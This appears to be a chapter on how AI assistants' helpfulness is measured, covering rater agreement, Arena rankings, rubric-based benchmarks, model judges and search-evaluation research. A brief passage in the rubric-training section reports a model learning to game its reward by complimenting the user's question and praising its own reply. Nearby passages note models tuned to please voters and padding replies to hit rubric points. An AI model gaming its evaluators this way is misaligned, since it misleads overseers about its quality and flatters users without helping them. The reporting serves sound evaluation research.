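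The requests also matter, because many of them supplied a text to summarize, rewrite or extract facts from, and a faithful summary is usually helpful. The same rater presumably gave all five scores, so a good or bad general impression may also have made them more alike. The 0.85 is good evidence that raters rarely call an inaccurate reply helpful when they recognize the inaccuracy, but much weaker evidence of whether an accurate reply would have helped the person who needed it.

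### Disagreement and what it costs

Two people who choose between two replies at random will agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that the raters OpenAI hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Those models are obsolete, but later studies have not found raters to be much more consistent. When Wang and colleagues asked volunteers with a computing education to rank three replies by helpfulness, the volunteers' agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts are inconsistent too, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

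Disagreement makes small improvements expensive to detect. Suppose a new version of an assistant is slightly better than the old one and would win 55% of comparisons between them. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with no more than a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. For a true win rate p, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

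where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p = 0.55, this gives about 780 comparisons.

If a quarter of the votes are flipped at random because raters misread something or click the wrong button, the new version wins 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 52.5% of the recorded votes. Its lead over 50% has halved, and because the formula squares that lead, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons, or 3,100.

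A quarter is a reasonable assumption. If one reply in each pair is clearly better and two raters independently pick the wrong one a quarter of the time, they will agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Some of the real disagreement surely came from differences in taste or nearly equal pairs, so the true error rate was probably lower.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid participants £9 an hour, and a typical participant took about 15 minutes to talk to two models and compare them. At that rate, detecting one small difference between two versions costs about £1,800 in pay if it takes 780 comparisons, and about £7,000 if it takes 3,100.

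More votes help only with random errors. If most raters favour the longer reply, or overlook the same false statement, extra votes will make the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

### Ranking assistants by public vote

Arena, a website where anyone can compare assistants, collects far more votes than a developer could easily pay for. Academic researchers started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now a company. A visitor types a request, receives replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than ten million monthly users. Unlike most paid raters, visitors judge replies to their own requests, although some are only testing the models.

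A simple win rate would overrate a model that had mostly faced weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving each AI model one score rather than scoring each reply. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead then corresponds to winning 64% of the time and a 10-point lead to about 51%, so voters prefer models a few points apart almost equally often.

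Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how much Arena processes votes before it ranks models. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to frequent pairings so that popular models don't dominate the calculation. It limits repeated requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations where the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name. It also excludes people whose votes look arbitrary. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary conversations. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

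It treats style in the same way. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, added four differences between the replies to the formula: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b + βd)))

where d is how much longer a's reply is and β is the advantage that voters give to length, which the computer estimates from all the votes. Suppose model a wins 60% of its comparisons with model b, and its replies are longer by an amount for which βd = 0.4. A gap of 0.4 is just enough to produce 60%, so the formula attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores.

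This correction is useful if voters prefer long replies just because they are long. But a reply may be longer because it mentions the bag-drop deadline, and then the correction removes credit that the model deserved. It's impossible to tell from the votes alone which happened. The effect of style also varies with the kind of request. In August 2025, Arena found that the effect was different for replies based on web searches, and went back to the uncorrected formula for that ranking.

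Arena has since added a correction for false statements. By July 2026, it had labelled more than two million claims from real conversations and combined the results with the votes, giving factual accuracy a weight of 25%. The company says that a model with many false claims can't reach the top of this ranking, and neither can one that is always accurate but otherwise unhelpful. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors have to switch this version on. Someone at Arena had to choose the 25%, because the votes don't determine how much accuracy should count relative to preference. A specification of a good answer would contain this kind of decision.

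### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena battles and concluded that the ranking favoured a few large companies. They objected mainly that these companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the highest score from many versions inflates it even if the versions are identical. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but luck in the voting typically moves a measured score 10 points up or down. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average.

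In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after the release. It dismissed a claim of more than 100 points as the product of a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. Arena also argued that a good test should help a company find its best version. This is a fair point about versions that really differ, and an 11-point gain would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to only about 51.6%. However, near the top of a close ranking, 11 points could change a model's place.

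New votes can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please voters, because the model may keep winning their votes without being more useful to them. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues were also concerned about who receives the data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.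 Arena also criticized a figure of under 9% for the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. This disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions, because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%.

Both sides had something at stake. Arena depends on public trust in its ranking. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena. They acknowledge that Cohere began the study after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely.

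Arena has adopted some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations. In its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models removed without notice and only 47 on the official list. A model that was tested privately now has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes. But companies may still test several private versions and see the results without publishing them, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how many versions they may test. Singh and colleagues had wanted every result published and suggested a maximum of three versions at a time.

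### Which voters?

Even a ranking without private testing would depend on who votes, and Arena's voters are self-selected. Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, built a ranking called HUMAINE from a more deliberate sample. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match the census. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns.

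Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models overall, but 13th on HELM, a collection of automatic tests. A model's rank among voters in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

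Rank differences can exaggerate disagreement, because many lower-ranked models had almost the same score and a small change could move them several places. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that careful sampling matters, though it has published the data for others to check. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which used a version of the data with 174,000 votes on 33 models, also found substantial differences between groups of voters on Arena. The models in HUMAINE's published analysis date from 2025, so its ranking is of little use for choosing an assistant now. Given the age differences, developers who pool comparisons from a mostly young group of raters risk hiding what a minority needs.

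Participants also compared the models on particular qualities, and their answers suggest what the overall votes measured. On trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring these qualities out. A request for a soup recipe, for example, gives the user little evidence about either model's ethics.

Participants over 55 saw no difference in how well the models performed the task in 39% of comparisons, yet they called an overall tie in only 12.5%. So in at least 26% of their comparisons, they chose an overall winner even though they thought both models had performed the task equally well. Style may have decided many of these votes, since participants of all ages called a tie on communication style in only 17% to 20% of comparisons.

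## Written criteria and model judges

An overall vote, like those in HUMAINE, doesn't record the voter's reason. Developers can instead ask experts to write down what a good reply would contain. These criteria, which are often weighted, form a rubric for grading replies to one request or one kind of request. A model judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare replies, can then apply the rubric to thousands of replies without taking more of the experts' time.

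### Scoring a letter to a landlord

Suppose a tenant writes, "The boiler's been out since Tuesday and we're all in one room, kids, dog and everything. Can you write to my landlord?" A housing adviser might list five criteria for the letter, each with a weight:

- gives the day the boiler stopped working: +5
- asks for a repair by a definite date: +4
- mentions that children live there: +2
- stays under 150 words: +1
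- threatens to stop paying rent: −6

The judge reads the request and the letter and marks each criterion as met or not. The last criterion describes a fault, so a letter that meets it loses points. The score is

S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₅m₅) / W

where w is a criterion's weight, m is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Here W is 12, the most a letter can earn.

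A short letter that gives the day, mentions the children and threatens to stop paying rent, but never asks for a repair, scores 5 + 2 + 1 − 6 = 2 points, or 17%. If the assistant removes the threat, the score rises to 8/12, or 67%, although the letter still doesn't ask for a repair. In a weighted sum, several small merits can make up for a missing essential. The adviser can limit this only by giving the essential so much weight that the other criteria hardly count.

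The following letter gets full marks: "Our boiler stopped working on Tuesday. My children and our dog are sharing the one warm room, so please have it repaired by Friday." But the tenancy agreement forbids pets, and the landlord learned about the dog from the letter. The adviser could add a criterion against mentioning the dog, worth −10, but the next tenant may have an unauthorized lodger instead. A broader criterion, that the letter should reveal nothing that could harm the tenant, would cover both cases, but a judge could apply it reliably only after reading the tenancy agreement.

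### Criteria written by doctors

OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of replies about health, in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising across 60 countries, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the number of criteria at 48,562, or about ten per conversation. The conversations are simulated, some generated automatically and others produced by people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

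OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 did the grading. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI also found that, on a set of general criteria, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

OpenAI claimed that language models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the test's examples. The models may score higher, but a rubric that mainly gives points for what a response includes favours writers who include a lot. A doctor who answers a worried patient in four sentences may be leaving things out on purpose.

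An average over 5,000 conversations can also hide how a model handles a particular problem. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Based on its reported percentages, about 89 of these concerned postpartum depression, 15 suicidal crisis, five eating disorders and three psychosis. A model could score zero instead of full marks on all three psychosis conversations and lose only 0.06 percentage points overall. The differences measured in the paper were modest, with mental-health scores ranging from 3.4 points below the overall scores to 4.7 points above. But three conversations are too few to show whether a model is safe for someone with psychosis.

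In September 2026, OpenAI released a separate test for mental health. According to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The new test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are of high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. The criteria had weights from −10 to 10 according to clinical importance.

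Two people working independently will probably think of more points than one, and a third person's review makes one clinician's pet theory less likely to affect the score. But because the conversations are synthetic, none of the three could ask the user what would have helped.

OpenAI generated four replies per model for each conversation and had another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade them. Newer models did better but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was. Diario TI does not regard the scores as independent clinical validation, because the same company designed the test, selected the judge and published the results.

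Because the benchmark is open, others can repeat the grading with a different judge. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) did this for the mental-health part of HealthBench, using judges from several companies after clinicians had reviewed the selection. In a separate 2026 evaluation, the research organization Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models from several developers. It also found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggle with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Transluce depended on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some of its access, but its result makes it less likely that a lenient judge alone explains the improvement OpenAI measured.

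### Experts comparing finished work

Experts who can examine the finished work don't need criteria written in advance. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks based on real work and written by professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience. The model receives reference files and must produce work such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

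An expert in the occupation then compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. According to the conference slides for *GDPval*, experts also justify their choice in writing. These explanations supply some of what a vote leaves out. For example, OpenAI could tell that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and its own GPT-5 on accuracy. Although OpenAI ran the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with outside experts judging that its work matched or beat the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

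These comparisons are slow and expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader that predicts which piece of work the experts would prefer. Its predictions matched the experts' preferences 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time, so the grader was 16 percentage points above chance and the experts were 21 points above. OpenAI offers the grader to other researchers as an experimental service but says it is not yet reliable enough to replace the experts.

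The five-point difference seems small partly because the experts often disagreed. If two professionals choose different versions of the same care plan, no grader can agree with both. The 66% therefore measures only how often the grader agreed with a particular expert, not how often it was right about the quality of the work.

### Criteria written by users

In November 2026, OpenAI turned from testing AI on work to testing it on private life. OpenAI's *LifeVal* describes the new benchmark, also called LifeVal, as a measure of how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, from finding childcare to handling government paperwork. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, which draws on CNN's reporting, says that to choose the tasks, OpenAI consulted surveys of how people spend their time and asked about 4,000 people what they wanted an assistant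 to do. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote tasks, the personal context they would give the model, and rubrics for judging whether it had succeeded.

In these rubrics, someone who wants the task done decides what counts as doing it well. The task therefore includes its context from the start, so raters don't have to imagine it.

But OpenAI required evidence that the writers were experts or knew what the right answer looked like, so they were not typical users. Someone who proposed a financial-planning task, for instance, was supposed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. This makes the rubrics more dependable, but many people ask for help with money because they have never had an adviser. A benchmark of this kind also leaves out tasks whose right answer nobody can describe beforehand.

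LifeVal has 169 tasks. OpenAI averages each model's score over several attempts at a task and gives every task equal weight, according to the Korean forum post *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). At the highest reasoning setting reported, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 80.0% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%. The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is probably too small to mean much with so few tasks, and GPT-5.6 cost about half as much to run.

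The jump from 49.3% to 80% is much too large to dismiss in this way, but it may overstate progress on everyday tasks in general. OpenAI had used LifeVal for a year to decide what to improve, so its models may have gained more on these 169 tasks than on tasks the 100 users didn't think of. GPT-6 Astra scored well above its average on all three published examples (93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% on organizing volunteers before a flood and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent with diabetes), so it must have done worse on average on the other tasks. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, outsiders couldn't check the scores at launch because they didn't have the full set of tasks, the grading code or margins of error.

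### Training on rubric scores

Developers can also use a rubric score as a reward in training, in place of the check that a mathematical answer equals 42. Suppose a model writes four letters to the landlord, which score 17%, 67%, 67% and 100%, an average of about 63%. Training makes the first letter much less likely, the middle two slightly more likely and the last much more likely. Unlike the check for 42, the rubric distinguishes a poor letter from a mediocre one. But if the last letter is the one that mentions the dog, training makes the model more likely to include a detail that harms the tenant.

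Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried the method on questions in medicine and science. They had a language model, rather than an expert, write each rubric from the question and a reference answer, using four categories of criteria. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the replies during training.

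On HealthBench, the best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms (as from 20% to 26%), than a model trained on a judge's single overall mark without a rubric. Written criteria evidently helped the judge give more useful feedback. But a model judge also grades HealthBench, so the experiment shows that training with one rubric and judge improved replies by the standards of another. It doesn't directly show that patients would have found the replies more useful.

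Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read all the criteria and chose an overall score itself, rather than when they calculated a weighted sum. This fits their instructions, under which leaving out an essential point "invalidates the response". A sum can only deduct points for such an omission, whereas a judge can treat it as decisive. But the judge then also decides how to weigh the criteria against one another, by a method nobody has written down.

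Later work has used rubrics in more settings. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that combining rubrics with automatic checks has worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalize a false step that happens to lead to the right number, which an answer key would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses subject experts to guide the rubrics for training agents. Dense rewards give feedback on many parts of the work instead of only the final result, which matters more for agents because one task may take hundreds of steps.

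Any reward that omits something gives the model an incentive to neglect it. If a rubric lists ten points worth mentioning and doesn't penalize length, the model can improve its score by mentioning everything that might be on the list. Penalizing length brings back the problem of deciding which points are worth a particular reader's time.

A model can also learn to influence the judge without doing what the criterion was meant to encourage. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their model had learned to begin replies by complimenting the user's question and to end them by explaining how good the reply was. Both habits raised the score without helping the user. The researchers examined the suspicious replies, wrote an additional rubric against these habits, and retrained the model with it. This worked for the habits they had found,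 but a developer who wants to know whether a model has learned others needs a judge that wasn't used in training, and preferably some human judges too.

### Where model judges go wrong

Model judges have some of the same weaknesses as human raters. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models compare two replies and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The researchers also padded 23 replies by repeating list items in different words. Two of the three judges preferred the padded reply 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. All these judges are obsolete, and GPT-4's result suggests that stronger models are less likely to prefer padded replies. A developer can deal with the order effect by running every comparison in both orders.

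Model judges can miss problems that experts notice. *CounselBench* (2025) collected experts' evaluations of replies to mental-health questions. The experts frequently flagged replies as unsafe, most notably for unauthorized medical advice. Model judges systematically overrated the replies and overlooked safety concerns the experts had identified. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, the study gave nine advanced models the same rubric as the experts, so a lack of written criteria doesn't explain what the judges missed.

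A high rate of overall agreement can hide a weakness like this. Suppose experts find dangerous advice in 20 of 1,000 replies. A judge that passes ten of those 20 and agrees with the experts on every other reply will match them 99% of the time, but it misses half of the dangerous replies. A judge that passed all 1,000 would still match them 98% of the time.

Developers can correct a model judge's average error by having experts grade a sample. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 replies. Experts then grade a random 500 of these and pass 78%, while the judge passed 84% of the same 500. The judge's pass rate was six points too high on the sample, so subtracting six points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 79% for all 10,000. Developers hope that many model verdicts and a small number of expert ones will together be as informative as many expert verdicts.

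Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a model judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it grades, no method of correcting those verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If the judge has graded a very large number of replies, the experts need to grade 1 − ρ² times as many as they would without it. Suppose the assistant answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. The judge is most helpful when all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then passes 60% of the answers and ρ² is 0.375, so a test that would have needed 1,000 expert labels needs 625. As both accuracies approach 100%, the number of labels falls towards 500 but never below it. In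 their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings.

The limit matters most for the newest and strongest models, because a developer may have no judge better than the model being tested. It doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, which a good rubric or answer key can make possible. A judge that can't diagnose a disease may still check whether a reply mentions the diagnosis a doctor has written down. But the doctor supplies the knowledge, and the saving comes from using the same rubric for many replies.

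### Could a good enough judge be the definition?

A model judge is an algorithm that takes a request and a reply, and can also take the user's context, so it avoids the limit on scorers that see only the request and reply. One could argue that a good enough judge would therefore be the algorithm for usefulness that nobody has written. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of comparisons without ties, while people agreed with one another in 81%. If a judge agrees with people at least as often as they agree with one another, it seems arbitrary to accept their verdicts and reject the judge's.

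It may also be easier to judge good work than to produce it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) sets out to exploit this difference in subjects that have no automatic check. Even people who would struggle to write a letter can see whether it asks for a repair by a definite date. But the difference is much smaller for criteria that aren't on the list. To realize that the letter shouldn't mention the dog, a judge needs the same knowledge of the tenant's situation as a good writer.

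The opposing view is that a model judge, like a reward model, predicts recorded human judgement and inherits its gaps. The agreement figures support both views. They show that a judge can do about as well as an additional human rater, but nobody treats one rater's opinion as the definition of a good reply.

Developers also replace their model judges. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.6 Sol for MentalHealthBench. If OpenAI regraded the old HealthBench replies with the newer model, some scores would almost certainly change. The replies would still be as useful to patients as before, so a judge's score can't define usefulness. OpenAI would presumably check which judge was closer to what physicians think, and treat the other as mistaken.

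A model judge can be right where the recorded verdicts are wrong, so "inherits its gaps" is too strong if it means otherwise. For example, three physicians might pass a reply that recommends two medicines that interact dangerously, and the judge might mark it down for that reason. The physicians might well change their minds when shown the evidence. The judge would then have improved on the record, and a developer who had trained it only to match the record would have lost that improvement. But the evidence about the medicines would settle the matter, and the judge's score would only have led the physicians to check it.

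Rubrics come closer to a definition than judges do, because people can read them and object to a particular line. HealthBench's 48,562 criteria are a fairly detailed specification of good replies to 5,000 conversations. Any other conversation needs either new criteria or general ones such as "asks for missing context", which the judge must then interpret. A model can write the new criteria, as one did for Gunjal and colleagues, using a reference answer they gave it. The tenant had no reference answer to supply, and may not have thought to mention the ban on pets until the landlord wrote back.

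## What users know that other judges do not

The tenant probably had the tenancy agreement at home, so they could have told a judge about its ban on pets. A housing adviser knows more about the law on repairs, and a model judge can read the letter faster, but neither has seen the agreement.

The case for the end user as judge depends on this difference in information. A rater has to guess most of the context, the c in U(x, y, c), whereas the user can compare the reply directly with their own purpose, knowledge and constraints. This argument holds even if users are no wiser or more careful than raters, but it gives no reason to trust users where they have no extra information.

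### Questions a user can and can't settle

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to cut her electricity bill, and it tells her to run the washing machine after midnight, when electricity is cheaper. Someone who wants to judge this reply could ask four things about it:

- Did she understand it? She can say so better than anyone else.
- Does it fit her case? She knows that the machine stands against the wall of a neighbour's bedroom, so the advice is no good to her.
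- Is it true? That depends on her tariff, and many tariffs charge the same price at all hours. Her opinion of the reply makes no difference to the price.
- Will it work? She may know better than anyone whether she would keep it up, but only her next few bills can show how much she saves.

A user's verdict on whether she understood an answer and whether it suits her situation is close to final, particularly when it is negative. If she says that she couldn't follow a sentence, or that she can't run the machine at night, others have little to dispute. A positive verdict is less reliable, because she may think she has understood when she hasn't, or overlook a fact about her own situation, as the tenant did with the dog.

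She may be a worse judge of whether the reply is true than a rater with ten minutes to look it up, because she asked without knowing the answer. Her thumbs-down, like a rater's vote, also wouldn't show whether the problem was the neighbour or the tariff.

### Relevance and usefulness in search

People who evaluate search engines were arguing about this long before AI assistants existed. In the traditional method, assessors read a query and some documents and mark how relevant each document is, which mostly means how well it matches the topic. A relevant document can still be useless to a searcher who has already read it or can't understand it. According to *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023), Wilson proposed in 1973 that relevance should take account of the searcher's situation, stock of information and goals. These closely match the user's constraints, knowledge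 and purpose.

Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the searcher's own estimate of the results' worth to them would be a near-ideal measure, if anyone could quantify it properly. In the second part of the paper, he expressed this worth as what people would have been willing to give up, for example in dollars, to use the system. A page that the searcher had read the day before would then be worth nothing, however well it matched the query. Cooper accepted that his procedure was impractical and outlined compromises. He proposed choosing between them partly by how plausible their simplifying assumptions were.

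Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, replied that how much a search improves the person's performance at their task is a better measure than their satisfaction. The two can differ when a search misses something. An inventor checking whether her idea is already patented will be delighted if a search finds nothing, even if it found nothing because it overlooked the one patent that matters. She can judge whether the results suit her purpose, but not what is missing from them.

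Breck, Burger and colleagues (2000) described the same problem in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, for systems that give short answers instead of lists of documents. Virginia, the United States and Earth are all correct answers to "Where was George Washington born?", but only Virginia is much use. "Where is Rochester?" has no single answer, because the United States has more than twenty Rochesters and the question doesn't show which one the person means. They also preferred "Vincent Price passed away on October 25, 1993" to "Yes" as an answer to whether the actor was dead, because the date gives the user some reason to believe it.

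Breck and colleagues concluded that, in a pure sense, "only humans can judge utility for users". This claim is weaker than the case for end users as judges, because the researchers didn't specify which humans, and the judges in their own study were official assessors who hadn't needed the answers. The researchers were also describing a program that compares answers with a key, which they defended as a cheap approximation for daily use, provided its mistakes didn't mislead developers.

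Assessors' relevance ratings do predict satisfaction to some extent. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) describes a study at Google in which a simple score for the relevance of the top three results had a correlation of 0.73 with searchers' satisfaction. That accounts for about 53% of the variation in satisfaction, which is a lot for such a crude measure. But higher relevance didn't guarantee higher satisfaction. For all except 14 points on the study's graph, another point had higher relevance and lower satisfaction.

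Searchers' own ratings of usefulness seem to predict their satisfaction better than assessors' ratings of relevance do. In a laboratory study, *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016) compared the two and found that a measure built on usefulness correlated more strongly with satisfaction. The slides for *Understanding Web Search Satisfaction* suggest this is because assessors found only a few documents irrelevant, but many more were not useful. Part of the advantage may exist because the same people rated both usefulness and satisfaction.

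Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, avoided this problem by having a language model estimate usefulness. They gave it the searcher's goal, the documents the searcher had opened, and behavioural data such as the time spent on each page. The model first picked out the very useful documents, then the fairly useful ones among those left, and so on. On data from a laboratory study, these labels predicted searchers' satisfaction better than relevance labels from either people or a model. The searchers' own usefulness ratings predicted satisfaction better still.

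The advantage was smaller on 9,547 queries from a commercial search engine. Predictions of satisfaction from behaviour alone scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Adding relevance labels raised the score to 0.58 at best, and adding usefulness labels raised it to 0.59. Experts supplied the satisfaction ratings after looking through each search, so the test shows only how well the labels predicted another outsider's opinion.

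The model's estimates were also a weak substitute for asking the searcher. GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.43 with searchers' own usefulness ratings across three datasets. Wang and colleagues had ratings from people who hadn't done the searches for only one of these datasets, where the correlation with searchers' ratings was 0.35 for those people and 0.38 for GPT-4o.

### Simulated researchers and real ones

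Unlike a search engine, which returns documents that somebody else wrote, an assistant can tailor its reply to the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied MyScholarQA, a tool that writes long, tailored reports on research questions, with references to papers. The user picks some papers that represent their interests, and a model uses these to infer a profile of what the user knows and believes, how they work and write, and whom they write for. The tool then proposes ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on a particular subject. The user can edit the profile and choose among the proposals before the tool writes the report.

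Balepur and colleagues began with an offline evaluation, which involved no users. They took research questions from an existing benchmark and paired each with published papers by computer scientists, some of whom worked close to the subject and some far from it. The papers stood in for a user, and a language model judged the results.

About 97% of the statements in MyScholarQA's profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. The judge preferred actions based on the profile to generic ones in more than 91% of comparisons. The finished reports ranked first or second against five other tools on four of five measures.

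The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used tools of this kind. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own, and spent 90 minutes thinking aloud while using MyScholarQA and judging what it produced. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and resulting changes to reports. One researcher reviewed all 1,044 judgements to find out what was wrong with the rest, and a colleague checked a sample. They found nine common kinds of error, none of which the offline evaluation had measured.

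One of these was overclaiming, where the profile states something about the user in general that is true of only some of their papers. For example, a scientist who once tested a method on hospital records might read that she specializes in medicine. The offline evaluation compared each statement with the papers it cited, and the hospital paper would support this statement. A judge would miss the mistake without knowing that the hospital paper was a side project.

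The most common complaint about actions, at 44%, was that they were too narrow. A scientist who asks how to test translation systems may want a broad survey, and an action that limits the report to legal documents would leave out most of what she needs. The offline evaluation checked whether an action contradicted the question, but an action can narrow a question without contradicting it.

In an earlier trial, five users liked the personalized and generic actions about equally, at roughly 60%, which gave a reason to doubt the judge's preference for personalized actions. The judge's 91% showed that these actions matched the profile, but users also wanted help with the question they had asked, which might have little to do with their previous papers.

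Balepur and colleagues tested whether the offline evaluation failed only because nobody had thought to measure these nine kinds of error. They told four model judges what to look for. For each kind of error, they took the outputs that users had disliked for that reason and matched each one with two outputs that the same user had liked. The judges received the definition of the error, six examples, and the material the user had seen, including the papers, and predicted whether the user was satisfied.

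Users liked two-thirds of the outputs, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 67% of the time. No judge did significantly better than this on any kind of error. Changing the number of examples or leaving out the definitions made little difference.

The result is striking, but the test was small. If users were dissatisfied with 27% of 1,044 outputs, there were about 280 complaints, or roughly 30 for each kind of error. With 30 complaints and 60 liked outputs, a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 60 times out of 90, and another judge would need about 68 correct answers to beat it at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers set a stricter threshold because they were making many comparisons. A judge with a modest ability to predict satisfaction could therefore easily have failed. The researchers also tested only general-purpose models, and they suggest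 that a judge trained on users' ratings might do better.

Some interview participants also made a mistake about a question of fact. MyScholarQA highlights the parts of a report that carry out each action. When the tool highlighted nothing for an action, these participants assumed that no research on the point existed, although the tool might have failed to find or mark it. Users who could say what they wanted from a report still couldn't tell from it whether relevant research existed.

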